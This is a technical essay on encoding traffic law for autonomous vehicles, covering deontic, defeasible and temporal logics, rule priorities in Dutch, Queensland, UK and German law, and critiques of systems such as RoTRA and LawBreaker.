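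Shea-Blymyer and Abbas most stress their finding about responsibility for other people's accidents. Under RSS, a car is responsible only for avoiding accidents between itself and another car, not between two others. Yet a car that brakes repeatedly may lead the driver behind to brake too, and a third car may then hit that driver's car. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret RSS as allowing a car not to refrain from facilitating such an accident. In the logic of "deliberately sees to it", refraining from refraining from an action is equivalent to doing it, so RSS would allow cars to facilitate accidents between others.

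RSS does have a gap, but the proof covers less than the examples suggest. A car deliberately sees to an accident only if it guarantees one, and repeated braking does not, because the drivers behind may still react in time. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas assume that the formula expresses facilitation. A rule against facilitating accidents would have to cover actions that raise their probability, which this logic cannot represent.

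### Where the values come from

*A Deontic Logic Analysis* assumes that all agents pursue a common goal and share one value function, which it justifies by the RSS assumption that all cars follow the same rules. On the street with the van, however, a cyclist and a passenger who is late for work would be unlikely to assign the same value to a near miss. In the highway example, the engineers chose the weights, and they chose the last set to show how an aggressive permission could arise. An obligation derived this way follows from the assigned numbers, whether or not they are right.

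Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (2022), largely accept this and use it to argue for their method. They reply that a utility function already contains ethical and social values, and that engineers should make them explicit. Their example is a car that is permitted to put other people at risk to protect its passengers. Unless somebody discovers that permission, other drivers cannot know whether it is dangerous to be near the car. They also say that "utilitarian" refers only to the use of utilities and does not commit the logic to any ethical theory.

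This is a good defence of the logic as an audit tool, but an audit can turn up thousands of obligations, including trivial ones such as the system's obligation to start in its starting state. A routine was therefore added that learns from a designer's feedback which obligations are interesting.

Scheutz and Little have a learning agent infer from expert demonstrations which actions are obligatory or permitted in certain states, rather than deriving duties from values. The quality of the demonstrations limits how accurate these labels can be. The agent must take the actions it has learned are obligatory, which reduces the number of situations it has to explore.

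### Adding probabilities

Dominance uses no probabilities, so in the table for the van, passing is optimal whether the chance of a hidden cyclist is one in two or one in a million. Passing would still be optimal if hitting the cyclist scored −1,000 instead of 0, because it is better than waiting when there is no cyclist.

The 2022 paper replaces dominance with expected value, in a logic called Expected Act Utilitarianism. The quality Q of an action K is an average over the moments m′ that may follow it, weighted by their probabilities and assuming that the agent then takes the best action K′ available:

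Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | m) · max Q(K′)

The optimal actions are those with the highest Q, and the agent ought to do whatever they all guarantee. Waiting is worth 5 and passing is worth 8(1 − p), where p is the probability of a hidden cyclist, so passing is better when p is below 3/8. When p is 1/5, passing is worth 6.4, so it is obligatory as well as permitted.

That conclusion is absurd, and it results from the scores. If hitting the cyclist scores −1,000, passing is better only when p is below about 0.3 per cent. Unlike dominance, expected value takes the size of the harm into account, but it makes every obligation depend on the exact numbers. It also leaves almost no actions optional. The car was free to wait or pass under dominance, but now one of the two is obligatory unless they tie exactly.

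Probabilities help with the missing duty not to collide. Formulas in the new logic can limit the chance of an event, so a car that cannot guarantee that nobody will hit it may still be able to guarantee that the chance of being hit stays below some threshold. A duty to do that is closer to what people expect of a careful driver than a duty to exclude every accident.

### Can values produce a legal duty?

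With the original scores, passing the van is permitted whether the centre line is solid or broken. The line affects the result only if somebody includes it in the values. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas state that formalising general traffic law is outside the scope of their analysis of RSS. According to Shea-Blymyer's survey, people commonly take norms to originate outside the agent. The duty not to cross a solid line comes from legislation and applies even on a deserted street where crossing would be better for everyone.

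Programmers could reproduce that duty to wait by lowering the value of every history in which the car crosses a solid line, until the best of them is worse than the worst history in which it waits. But they would have to know already that crossing was prohibited. It is simpler to give every lawful history the value 1 and every unlawful one the value 0. As long as some action guarantees a lawful history, the optimal actions are exactly those that guarantee one, and the car's obligations are what these actions have in common. This method was used for the 200 trajectories. The values only record which histories are lawful, and the difficulty lies in determining that.

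If the rules exclude every candidate, all histories score 0 and every action is optimal, including driving on the pavement. More finely graded values would pick out the least bad action and might make it obligatory. In both cases at least one action is optimal, so the logic can never label every candidate prohibited. A planner would receive a permitted action without warning that the car was about to break the law.

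Shea-Blymyer acknowledges that the logic cannot adequately express genuine moral dilemmas or obligations that an agent cannot meet, although people reason about both. One proposed remedy is defeasible logic, in which a stronger consideration can override a conclusion that would otherwise hold. He also reports an objection that if the logic releases agents from obligations they cannot meet, it may be impossible to tell whether an agent violated a norm or had permission to ignore it.

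Later work gives obligations a more independent role. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas look for conflicts between what an agent ought to do and what it does, and for ways to modify its policy to remove them. Engineers could then take an obligation from the traffic code and adjust a car's driving policy to meet it, provided they can first establish what the code requires.

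## Traffic rules with exceptions and priorities

A single traffic rule is seldom enough to classify an action. The rule against crossing a solid line may have an exception for obstructions, a police officer may wave the car across even when there is no obstruction, and a general ban on causing danger always applies. A program therefore needs every rule relevant to the manoeuvre, and a ranking to apply when they conflict.

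### Which Dutch rule prevails

Prakken's case study shows that Dutch lawmakers have written down much of this ranking. The Road Traffic Act 1994, a statute, ranks above the Traffic Rules and Signs Regulations 1990, which contain most of the concrete rules. Most of these rules are obligations, with exceptions written as permissions. The duty to keep to the right, for example, has exceptions for cyclists riding in pairs, for motorway traffic jams and for roundabouts.

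The drafters of the Regulations deliberately separated general rules from exceptions, which makes it easy to apply the legal principle that a specific rule prevails over a general one. Some exceptions are themselves obligations. For example, drivers at junctions must give way to traffic from the right, but a driver on an unpaved road must give way to drivers on a paved one, and all drivers must give way to trams. Other conflicts between rules need a separate ranking.

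| Conflict | What prevails | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic sign and traffic rule | The sign | Article 63 of the Regulations |
| Temporary sign and permanent sign | The temporary sign | Article 63a |
| Two speed limits | The lower limit | Article 63b |
| Traffic light and sign about giving way | The light | Article 64 |
| Official's instruction and a sign or rule | The instruction | Article 84 |
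| Ban on causing danger or impeding traffic and any rule in the Regulations | The ban | Article 5 of the Act, which ranks above the Regulations |
| Duty to give way during a special manoeuvre and other rules on giving way | The special-manoeuvre duty | Supreme Court ruling of 2002 |

Article 5 is both a fallback prohibition and an implicit exception to all the specific rules. If doing what the Regulations permit, or even require, would cause danger or impede traffic, the permission or obligation no longer holds, because a statute prevails over a lower regulation. A rule that let drivers pass a stationary van would therefore not cover passing it when a cyclist is oncoming. The article's wording is vague, and its prohibitions on causing danger and impeding traffic can conflict. A car that stays behind the van may impede the drivers behind it, but pulling out may endanger the cyclist, and Article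 5 doesn't give either prohibition priority.

A court ruling settled the last conflict in the table, which the legislation had left open. Article 54 requires drivers who carry out a special manoeuvre, such as pulling away, reversing, turning or changing lanes, to give way to all other traffic. But the general priority rules can require some of that traffic to give way to the manoeuvring driver. In September 2002 the Dutch Supreme Court decided that Article 54 overrides all the other priority rules. A programmer who encoded only the legislation would have two conflicting duties and no ranking between them. If pulling out into the oncoming lane counts as changing lanes, the ruling also means that the car behind the van must give way to all other traffic.

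Some conflicts may still have no answer. If an officer orders a car to stop on a junction, Article 84 gives the order priority over the rule against blocking junctions. It also gives priority to an officer's instruction to cross the solid line. But if a cyclist is approaching, crossing could cause danger. The duty to follow officials' instructions and the ban on causing danger are both in the Act, so neither prevails as higher law. Leenes and Lucivero, who studied the problem mainly from the legal side, warned that established principles may not resolve every subtle conflict. Prakken expects the explicit priority rules, case law and the two general principles to handle the conflicts that are likely to arise.

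Civil liability is a further reason for a car to drive cautiously, but it does not change whether an action is prohibited, permitted or obligatory. Under Article 185 of the Act, the owner of a motor vehicle is liable for injuring a cyclist or pedestrian unless the accident was due to force majeure, and Dutch courts seldom accept that defence. For example, they consider cyclists riding without lights likely enough that drivers must allow for them. An owner can therefore be liable even if the car broke no traffic rule. Prakken concludes that drivers should do everything reasonable to avoid collisions, which is useful guidance for a planner but does not prohibit any particular trajectory.

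### How defeasible deontic logic reaches a conclusion

Ordinary logic handles exceptions badly. If "no car may cross a solid line" is true without qualification, adding "this car may cross" produces a contradiction. Defeasible deontic logic avoids this by allowing one rule to defeat another. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2022), in *Traffic Rule Formalization for Autonomous Vehicle*, use it to encode the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. A program that reasons this way works with five types of information:

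- A fact is a statement about the scene that the program takes as true, such as "the van is stationary".
- A strict rule, A → B, has no exceptions. If something is a motorbike, it is a vehicle.
- A defeasible rule, A ⇒ B, supports B unless something defeats it. Most traffic rules are of this type.
- A defeater can block a conclusion but cannot establish one.
- A superiority relation, such as r1 > r2, records that r1 prevails over r2 when their conclusions conflict.

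Bhuiyan and colleagues illustrate exceptions and priorities with edge filtering, riding a motorbike along the edge of the road past slower traffic. Let r1 be the rule that motorbikes may edge filter and r2 the rule that vehicles may not. A motorbike is a vehicle, so both rules apply and the program can draw neither conclusion. If the programmer adds r1 > r2, which gives r1 priority, the motorbike may edge filter. A defeater for riders without the required licence could block this permission, but it would not by itself prove that edge filtering is prohibited.

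The deontic part of the logic marks what a rule's conclusion does. Besides O(p) for obligations, it uses F(p) for prohibitions, and P(p) here stands for an explicit permission. F(p) conflicts with both O(p) and P(p). Conclusions that follow from the facts by strict rules alone cannot be defeated. For any other conclusion, the program proceeds as follows:

1. It looks for a rule that supports the conclusion and whose conditions all hold in the scene.
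2. It collects every rule that supports a conflicting conclusion and whose conditions also hold. These are the attackers.
3. It checks whether each attacker loses to some applicable rule on the conclusion's own side.

The program proves the conclusion if every attacker is defeated. A single undefeated attacker blocks the conclusion but does not by itself prove the opposite, which has to pass the same test.

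The method is fast enough in principle for use in a moving car. Maher showed in 2001 that computing time grows only linearly with the size of the rule set for the basic propositional version, which has no deontic operators.

### The solid line with and without an exception

Suppose a traffic code contains four rules that bear on the car behind the van:

- r1: solid line ⇒ F(cross)
- r2: solid line and stationary obstruction ahead ⇒ P(cross)
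- r3: oncoming traffic ⇒ F(cross)
- r4: ⇒ F(drive on the pavement)

The fourth rule has no conditions, so it always applies. The code also contains two priorities, r2 > r1 and r3 > r2. The third rule resembles Dutch Article 54 and a provision of the UK Highway Code. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (2021) quotes the UK provision, which advises drivers to give way to oncoming vehicles before passing parked vehicles or other obstructions.

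If the road ahead is empty, only r1 applies to crossing the line, and F(cross) follows. Once the van is standing there, r2 also applies. To prove P(cross), the program starts from r2, finds that r1 is the only attacker, and defeats it using r2 > r1. It can no longer prove F(cross), because the only supporting rule, r1, cannot defeat r2. If a cyclist then appears in the oncoming lane, r3 also applies. The program can prove F(cross) again because r3 defeats r2, the only rule that permits crossing. It does not have to rank r3 against r1 because both prohibit crossing.

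As before, waiting is obligatory if the rules prohibit all the alternatives. The table compares this code with the same code without r2.

| Candidate action | Code without the exception | Code with the exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | Obligatory | Optional if the oncoming lane is empty, obligatory if a cyclist is approaching |
| Cross the line now | Prohibited | Optional |
| Cross with a cyclist approaching | Prohibited | Prohibited |
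| Mount the pavement | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Dutch law appears to belong in the middle column, because Prakken considers such a manoeuvre illegal even when nobody is approaching. Adding the exception gives the solid line the same effect in this scene as a broken one. Two classes change even though the street, the van and the trajectories stay the same. A car that crosses a border may therefore need a different set of rules.

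Omitting a priority can be more dangerous than omitting an exception. If the programmer forgets r3 > r2, then with the van ahead and a cyclist approaching, r2 blocks F(cross) and r3 blocks P(cross), so the program proves neither. A component that treats everything not provably prohibited as permitted will then label driving toward the cyclist as permitted. If the programmer forgets r2 instead, the car just waits behind the van. The component should therefore report a blocked conclusion as an unresolved conflict, and a cautious planner would treat the action as prohibited until someone ranks the rules.

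### Writing exceptions into the rules

Programmers can also avoid priorities by writing the exceptions into each rule's conditions. In the example, r1 would become "if there is a solid line and no stationary obstruction ahead, crossing is prohibited". Prakken demonstrates this with the duty to keep to the rightmost lane, which applies if the car is driving on a public road and no exception holds. Exceptions include a traffic jam on a motorway and an official signalling the driver to leave the lane. The permission for traffic jams needs its own exception clause, because an official can overrule that permission too. The program also needs a statement that the listed exceptions are the only ones, since otherwise it could never establish that none applies.

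Prakken favours explicit exceptions when engineers check the car's design against the law and the car does not reason about the law. For example, an engineer who wants the car to choose the fastest-moving lane in a traffic jam can link this behaviour to the permission for traffic jams and the list of its exceptions. With priorities, the justification is spread over several rules and their rankings. However, rules rewritten with explicit exceptions no longer resemble the legislation, which makes them harder to check and update. Prakken therefore suggests that programmers first encode the law as it stands, with its hierarchy, and then have software convert it into rules with explicit exceptions. Lawmakers could use the first version to find conflicts that their own priority rules do not resolve.

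Manas and Paschke (2023), in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, write exceptions into the rules. They distinguish an exception, where a rule does not apply or another rule overrides it, from a violation, where a driver breaks a rule. In their main example, from German law, a car must stop before the stop line at a red light but may cross the line to make way for an ambulance or another emergency vehicle. Without the exception, a monitoring program would report a violation whenever a car correctly crossed the line to make way.

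Manas and Paschke's formula requires that whenever the car is at an intersection with a red light, either it has stopped before the line, or an emergency vehicle is behind it and it crosses the line. They tested the formula on simulated scenes. In one, the car crosses the line and the emergency vehicle gets through. For the other, they changed the car's recorded positions so that it stays where it is and the emergency vehicle runs into it. They classify this as a violation because the car had to make way.

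As written, however, the formula does not support that verdict. A car that stays stopped at the line satisfies the first half of the "either … or", even with an emergency vehicle behind it. The formula therefore only permits crossing, whereas the duty to make way makes it obligatory. To express the duty, programmers would have to remove the option of stopping whenever an emergency vehicle is behind the car and the way ahead is safe. In defeasible deontic logic, the stronger rule would have to conclude O(cross), which prohibits waiting, instead of P(cross), which leaves the driver a choice.

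Manas and Paschke tested only one other exception, in which a car must stop at a green light because a pedestrian is on the crossing. They used one compliant and one non-compliant scene for each exception and assumed that the software had recognised the situation correctly. Checking one rule took about 2.7 seconds on average, more than five times the half-second planning cycle of the NIST architecture. Running the check only when an emergency vehicle or pedestrian is present, as they suggest, would save computing time, but the car most needs a quick answer in those situations.

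### Encoding Queensland's overtaking rules

Bhuiyan and colleagues tested defeasible deontic logic on real legislation and compared the results with human judgments. They encoded the rules by hand, first dividing the text into atoms, which are simple statements such as "the driver can safely overtake the vehicle". They then identified what each provision obliges, prohibits or permits, wrote it as an if-then rule, and translated that rule into the logic.

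Queensland's Rule 140 prohibits overtaking unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. The encoded version contains an unconditional prohibition, a permission with those two conditions, and a priority for the permission over the prohibition. This is useful for a car with imperfect sensors, because if the program cannot establish that the view is clear, the permission does not apply and overtaking remains prohibited. In the rules for the van, by contrast, r3 prohibits crossing only if the program has detected oncoming traffic, so a cyclist hidden by the van would not trigger it. Programmers could correct this by making a clear view a condition of r2.

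Rule 141 prohibits overtaking on the left, which in Australia is the side nearer the kerb. The encoding has one general prohibition and seven permissions, which cover cyclists, multi-lane roads, vehicles turning right or making a U-turn, stationary vehicles and two types of filtering by motorbikes. The permission for stationary vehicles contains an error. The legislation allows a driver to pass a stationary vehicle on the left if that is safe, but the published encoding reuses an atom from the provision on multi-lane roads and requires that the driver can overtake safely *in a marked lane*. On a road without marked lanes, the program would therefore label a lawful manoeuvre as prohibited.

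Such differences are common when people encode law by hand. Bhuiyan and colleagues cite Witt and colleagues, who found that team members produced widely varying encodings, at least in form, and that a shared method and naming convention greatly increased agreement. The Queensland project therefore uses five fixed sentence patterns for atoms. These make encodings more uniform, but they would not have revealed the error in Rule 141, where the atom is correctly formed but has the wrong meaning.

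For the evaluation, they built a program that checks compliance and applied it to 40 overtaking manoeuvres, five in each of eight traffic scenarios. In each scenario one manoeuvre was clearly legal, one clearly illegal and three borderline, with distances or other values close to the program's thresholds. Ordinary drivers and experts then judged whether each manoeuvre was legal and, if not, why.

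| Type of manoeuvre | Agreement on whether it was legal | Agreement on the reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 84% | 86% |
| Borderline | 59% | 59% |

Bhuiyan and colleagues consider the result promising and think agreement was low on borderline cases because these cases really were borderline. That is plausible, because two people guessing at random between "legal" and "illegal" would agree half the time. But agreement would also be low if the program's thresholds were slightly wrong. The 84 per cent agreement on manoeuvres that the researchers had designed to be obvious means that either the program or the participant was wrong in about one judgment in six, but it doesn't show which. The figure also combines drivers with experts, so it doesn't show how often the program agreed with people who know the law.

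Even perfect agreement would not prove that the encoding was legally correct. Bhuiyan and colleagues point out that only the courts can interpret legislation authoritatively under the Australian constitution, so they had no official answers to compare with. Their study therefore measures how closely the program matches people's understanding of the rules, which is useful evidence for a car that shares the road with them. A later paper, *Driving Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicle According to Queensland Overtaking Traffic Rules* (Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, 2023), moved from checking manoeuvres to making driving decisions under the same rules.

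### "Must" and "should" in the Highway Code

In the UK Highway Code, rules that use "must" have legal backing, while rules that use "should" are advice. According to *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sartor and Wyner, 2025), most of the Code's rules are not binding on their own, but police and courts may use them after an accident to decide who is liable or how severe a penalty should be.

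Advice does not need its own deontic class, because an optional action can still be recommended or discouraged. The Code only advises drivers to return to the left lane after overtaking, so a component that labelled staying in the overtaking lane as prohibited would misstate the law. Treating advice as binding could also make every candidate plan prohibited when two pieces of advice conflict. But a component that returned only "optional" would discard information the planner needs. The simplest solution is for the component to give optional actions a second label, "advised" or "advised against", which the planner uses when comparing permitted plans.

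*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022) describes RoTRA, a program that distinguishes "must" from "should". The car sends RoTRA a description of the situation, and RoTRA returns a list of actions, each labelled with one of the two words. It does not drive the car or choose its actions. The description gives the context (standard driving or an emergency), the car's beliefs, such as "the light is red", and its intentions, such as "approach the traffic light". A rule applies if its context matches and the car has reported all the beliefs and intentions in the rule.

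Collenette and colleagues analysed all 307 rules of the Code by hand. They left out those that do not concern autonomous cars, such as the advice against wearing tinted glasses in poor visibility, and split others into several parts. They wrote the resulting 313 rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. For example, if a car with its fog lights on reports clear visibility, RoTRA returns four duties: to turn the fog lights off, to drive with care and attention, to show consideration for others and not to drive dangerously.

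RoTRA has two labels, and neither means "may". When visibility is seriously reduced, the Code requires headlights and adds that drivers "may also use front or rear fog lights". RoTRA's version of this rule returns "should" for the fog lights, which turns a permission into advice. The change is harmless here, but the same substitution would turn a permission to pass a van into a recommendation.

Collenette and colleagues tested the system by simulating cars on a simple grid. One car followed everything RoTRA returned. Another, which they called "morally bankrupt", followed only the "must" actions and otherwise tried to finish as fast as possible.

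| Situation | Car that follows "must" and "should" | Car that follows only "must" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic light | Obeys the light | Obeys the light |
| Overtaking | Overtakes safely and returns to the left lane | Overtakes safely but stays in the overtaking lane |
| Turning right | Waits for oncoming traffic | Turns in front of oncoming traffic |

Collenette and colleagues say that the second car, strictly speaking, drives legally, but they would fail it in a driving test. Its legality is questionable for the right turn, because RoTRA returns consideration for others, and care and attention, as things the car *must* do, and they acknowledge that the car violated both. It broke these duties because nobody had translated them into specific behaviour. Collenette and colleagues suggest that following the "should" rules can often stand in for such abstract duties. Advice then helps determine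 whether an action is prohibited, as well as which permitted action to choose. If a car ignores the advice to give way before passing a parked van and forces a cyclist to brake, it has probably also failed to drive with care.

RoTRA handles exceptions less well. Collenette and colleagues found that the Code has an implicit hierarchy much like the Dutch one. In the Code, directions from people such as police officers override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override everyday rules. They did not model this hierarchy, and RoTRA does not check whether its recommendations conflict. If a "must" conflicts with a "should", they expect the car to follow the "must", and if two "should" rules conflict, the car may choose between them. For conflicts between two "must" rules, they propose checking all the "must" rules for consistency, which they consider practical because there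 are few of them.

Because of how RoTRA matches rules, an additional belief within one context can make more rules apply but cannot stop a rule from applying. Suppose a RoTRA rule prohibits a car from crossing a solid line when it believes one is there. If the car also believes that a van is blocking the lane, the rule still applies and RoTRA still returns the prohibition. To encode an exception for obstructions, the programmer would have to add a condition such as "no obstruction ahead" to the original rule, and the car would have to report that belief whenever it was true. Prakken describes the same rewriting, but in RoTRA the programmer has to do it by hand for every exception.

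Simple matching makes the program fast. In Collenette and colleagues' example of a car approaching a red light, RoTRA took about a thousandth of a second on a desktop computer. At that speed, a car could use it to check each of 200 trajectories separately within a half-second planning cycle, provided its sensors had already supplied the beliefs.

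## Writing a traffic rule as a formula a computer can check

RoTRA relies on the car to supply its beliefs about the scene, but for rules about distance or timing, a program has to calculate from positions and speeds whether the rule's conditions hold. It has to do this for every moment of a drive, because a car can comply for a minute and then break the rule for a second. Engineers usually write such rules in temporal logic. The duty to keep a safe distance is a good example because the legal wording is short and the physics is simple.

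### From the legal sentence to a logical form

Section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations (StVO) requires drivers, "as a rule", to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to pull up safely even if it suddenly slows down or stops. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, translated this and other rules for dual carriageways into formulas. They worked from the StVO, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court rulings, in three steps:

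1. Split the rule into a premise, which describes when it applies, and a conclusion, which describes what the driver must then do. A rule without a premise always applies.
2. Find the exceptions and add the negation of each one to the premise.
3. Break both parts down into predicates, which are conditions on the traffic scene that a program evaluates as true or false.

Every rule has the form □(premise → conclusion), where □ means "at every moment". The distance rule has no premise, so it becomes □(safe distance ahead).

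The formula omits the phrase "as a rule", which allows for exceptions. If another car cuts in just ahead, the driver behind immediately violates the formula despite having done nothing wrong.

### Calculating the required gap

The formula is useless until a program can evaluate "safe distance ahead". Suppose the rear car travels at speed v_r and the front car at v_f, and both brake at the same rate a. The front car needs v_f²/(2a) to stop. The rear car travels v_r·t during its reaction time t and then needs v_r²/(2a) to stop. It stops behind the front car if the gap at the start is larger than

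d = v_r·t + v_r²/(2a) − v_f²/(2a)

If the rear car is travelling at 30 m/s and the front car at 25 m/s, both brake at 8 m/s², and the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, the required gap is 15 + 56.25 − 39.06, or about 32 metres.

The gap depends heavily on the assumptions. A reaction time of one second, which Esterle and colleagues used, raises it to 47 metres. If the front car stops instantly because it hits an obstacle, the last term disappears and the gap rises to 71 metres, even with the shorter reaction time. The wording of the StVO doesn't specify which case a driver must allow for.

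The formula also compares only the points where the cars stop, which is not enough if the rear car brakes harder than the front one. Suppose the front car brakes at 2 m/s² from 10 m/s, and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s with no delay. Both need 25 metres to stop, so the formula gives a required gap of zero. But a rear car one metre behind would hit the front car almost at once, while both are still moving.

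Mistakes of this type are a good reason to prove a predicate correct as well as test it. Esterle and colleagues report that Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff proved the safe-distance predicate correct in 2016 using a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. Rizaldi and colleagues later used the predicate in a formula for overtaking, which they defined as changing lanes, passing and returning, and they did this work in the prover Isabelle/HOL. The formula requires the car to have a safe distance to the vehicle behind it in the new lane, both when it pulls out and when it returns. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) write in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* that such proofs can guarantee, under the stated assumptions, that a car following the formal rules avoids specific bad outcomes. The proofs do not show that the assumptions,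 such as a reaction time of half a second, are right.

### How RSS changes the formula

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the Mobileye proposal, makes more pessimistic assumptions. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during its reaction time t, and it then brakes only at a guaranteed minimum rate b. The front car may brake at a higher maximum rate c. The required gap is

d = v_r·t + ½a·t² + (v_r + a·t)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2c)

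or zero if the result is negative. If the rear car doesn't accelerate and both cars brake at the same rate, this reduces to the previous formula.

If the rear car in the example accelerates at 2 m/s² during its half-second reaction time, it reaches 31 m/s and the required gap grows from 32 to 36 metres. If it can also be relied on to brake at only 4 m/s², while the front car may still brake at 8 m/s², the gap grows to 96 metres. A manufacturer's assumption about braking can therefore matter more than its choice of formula.

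Either version can serve as the predicate without changing the logic around it. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) makes the same point about its formulas for dangerous situations, which use the RSS distance but would also work with another measure, such as time to collision.

### Checking a recorded drive

Once the predicate is defined, a program can check the rule against a recording. In this invented example, the rear car catches up with the front car and then brakes. The required gap is calculated from the first formula, using a reaction time of 0.5 seconds.

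| Time (s) | Rear car (m/s) | Front car (m/s) | Actual gap (m) | Required gap (m) | Margin (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30 | 25 | 40 | 32.2 | +7.8 |
| 1 | 30 | 25 | 35 | 32.2 | +2.8 |
| 2 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 32.2 | −2.2 |
| 3 | 25 | 25 | 27.5 | 12.5 | +15.0 |

The predicate is false at two seconds, so □(safe distance ahead) is false for the whole drive. At three seconds the gap is even smaller, but the car complies again because it has slowed down.

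A program can check a candidate trajectory the same way before the car drives it, using the front car's predicted positions and speeds.

### Linear, metric and signal temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses the order of events, using operators for "eventually" (◇), "next" and "until" besides "always". Esterle and colleagues use "until" to describe passing on the right, where the car is behind another vehicle until it is to that vehicle's right, and then stays on the right until it is in front. In *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, Schwammberger and Alves (2021) write the UK stop-sign rule in LTL. The car stops until there is a safe gap, and the gap must last until the car enters the junction. But LTL treats "safe gap" as a single predicate without breaking it down, so they extended a spatial logic whose formulas can describe the car's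 own space, the free space ahead of it and the junction beyond as adjacent stretches of road.

LTL has no convenient way to express durations. The formula □(cut-in → ◇ safe distance) excuses a driver who is too close after a cut-in as long as the driver eventually restores a safe distance, even an hour later. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits to the operators, so □(cut-in → ◇[0,3] safe distance) requires the driver to restore it within three seconds.

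Signal temporal logic (STL) also has time limits, and its predicates compare measured quantities, such as speed < 80. It can therefore return a graded score, usually called robustness, as well as true or false. A program calculates the score as follows:

- For a comparison, the score is the margin, for example the actual gap minus the required gap.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the lowest score of its parts, and "or" takes the highest.
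- "Always" takes the lowest score over time, and "eventually" takes the highest.

The recorded drive above scores −2.2, because at its worst moment the car was 2.2 metres short. A drive that obeyed the rule throughout, with a smallest margin of 2.8 metres, would score +2.8.

The score depends only on the worst moment, so a driver who is 2.2 metres too close for a tenth of a second gets the same score as one who is that close for ten minutes. When a formula joins several rules with "and", computing the score may require comparing metres with kilometres per hour, and the result then depends on the units. Programmers have to scale the quantities first by deciding how many metres of missing distance are as bad as 1 km/h of speeding.

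### What human drivers do under these formulas

Esterle and colleagues wrote six traffic rules as LTL formulas: safe distance, safe lane changes, no passing on the right, a sufficient speed advantage when overtaking, no accelerating while being overtaken, and the zipper merge, in which cars from two lanes take turns where one lane ends. They converted each formula into an automaton that tracks compliance step by step, and ran the automata on recordings of human drivers merging in Germany and China.

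| Rule | German recording | Chinese recording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe distance ahead | Violated about 8% of the time | Violated about 4% of the time |
| Safe distance behind when changing lanes | Violated in about one lane change in four | Similar |
| Zipper merge | Violated by about 1% of vehicles | Violated by more than 2% of vehicles |

These figures may reflect the formulas as much as the drivers. Esterle and colleagues found more violations of the safe distance than Rizaldi and colleagues had, and they attribute the difference to having included a reaction time. They also used the recordings to find errors in their predicates, reasoning that a rule nearly everybody breaks has probably been formalised wrongly. This test helps find formulas that are too strict, but it can miss those that are too lenient, because they produce few violations and so look correct.

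The StVO's own rules can conflict at a zipper merge. The StVO gives traffic on the main carriageway the right of way but requires drivers in a continuing lane to let others merge in turn, and it does not make either rule an exception to the other. Esterle and colleagues left the right-of-way rule for later work. If both rules were formulas, a driver on the main carriageway might have to break one of them, and temporal logic has no ranking to determine which rule takes priority.

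Maierhofer, Althoff and colleagues covered more of the road network. According to the survey by Manas and colleagues, they first translated German and Vienna Convention rules for interstates, including safe distance and overtaking, and then used MTL for right of way and traffic lights at urban intersections. They combined several legal provisions and court decisions into each formula, so a few formulas cover many situations. But as with Prakken's explicit exceptions, the formulas no longer match the legislation provision by provision.

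### Where explicit permissions go

Such a formula returns "complies" or "violates" for one trajectory at a time. A component can compare these results across many trajectories to work out which actions are prohibited, permitted and obligatory, as in the example of the 200 trajectories.

Checking drives for violations cannot recover explicit permissions, because no drive can violate a permission. In their second step, Esterle and colleagues therefore turn every permission into a negated exception. For example, the StVO permits traffic on the right to move faster than traffic on the left when traffic is dense, so their formula against passing on the right includes "traffic is not dense" in its premise. In dense traffic the premise is false, so the formula is true whatever the car does.

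If the law has an exception for obstructions, the rule for a car behind the delivery van becomes □(solid line and no obstruction → do not cross). Once the van blocks the lane, waiting and crossing both comply. Crossing the middle of a road with no centre line also complies, and the program returns the same result for it, although a norm explicitly permits only the crossing around the van. If an engineer later adds a rule against entering the oncoming lane, the formula does not record whether the permission to pass obstructions overrides the new rule, so the engineer has to go back to the legislation.

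A program can preserve a little more information by reporting separately whether the premise was true, which gives three results: "not applicable", "complied" and "violated". Esterle and colleagues calculated violations both ways and found that unsafe lane changes took up a negligible share of the total driving time but about a quarter of the moments when the rule applied. "Not applicable" still covers both an explicit permission and a gap in the law.

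Alves and Schwammberger (2022), in *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification*, discuss the green arrow, which lets drivers make a turn that the red-light rule forbids. To find such conflicts before anyone merges the rules, they propose modelling each rule as a timed automaton (a set of states with clocks) and running the automata side by side in a model checker. They had not yet searched for conflicts this way, and they expected the priorities between conflicting rules to depend on the situation.

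### Testing driving software with LawBreaker

Programmers can also turn a permission into a duty by mistake. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) expresses Chinese traffic regulations in a language based on STL and uses them to test Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in a simulator. Article 38 allows vehicles to pass on a green light. In the published formula, if the light is green and nobody ahead has priority, the car *must* be moving within two time steps. The article also allows vehicles to turn right on red if they do not hinder others, and the formula again requires them to move.

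As a result, LawBreaker reports a violation if Apollo stays behind a stationary vehicle at a junction after the light turns green. Article 38 itself doesn't require anyone to pass, though staying there may be inefficient and another rule may forbid obstructing traffic. A component that used this formula to label candidates would classify waiting as prohibited when it might be the cautious choice.

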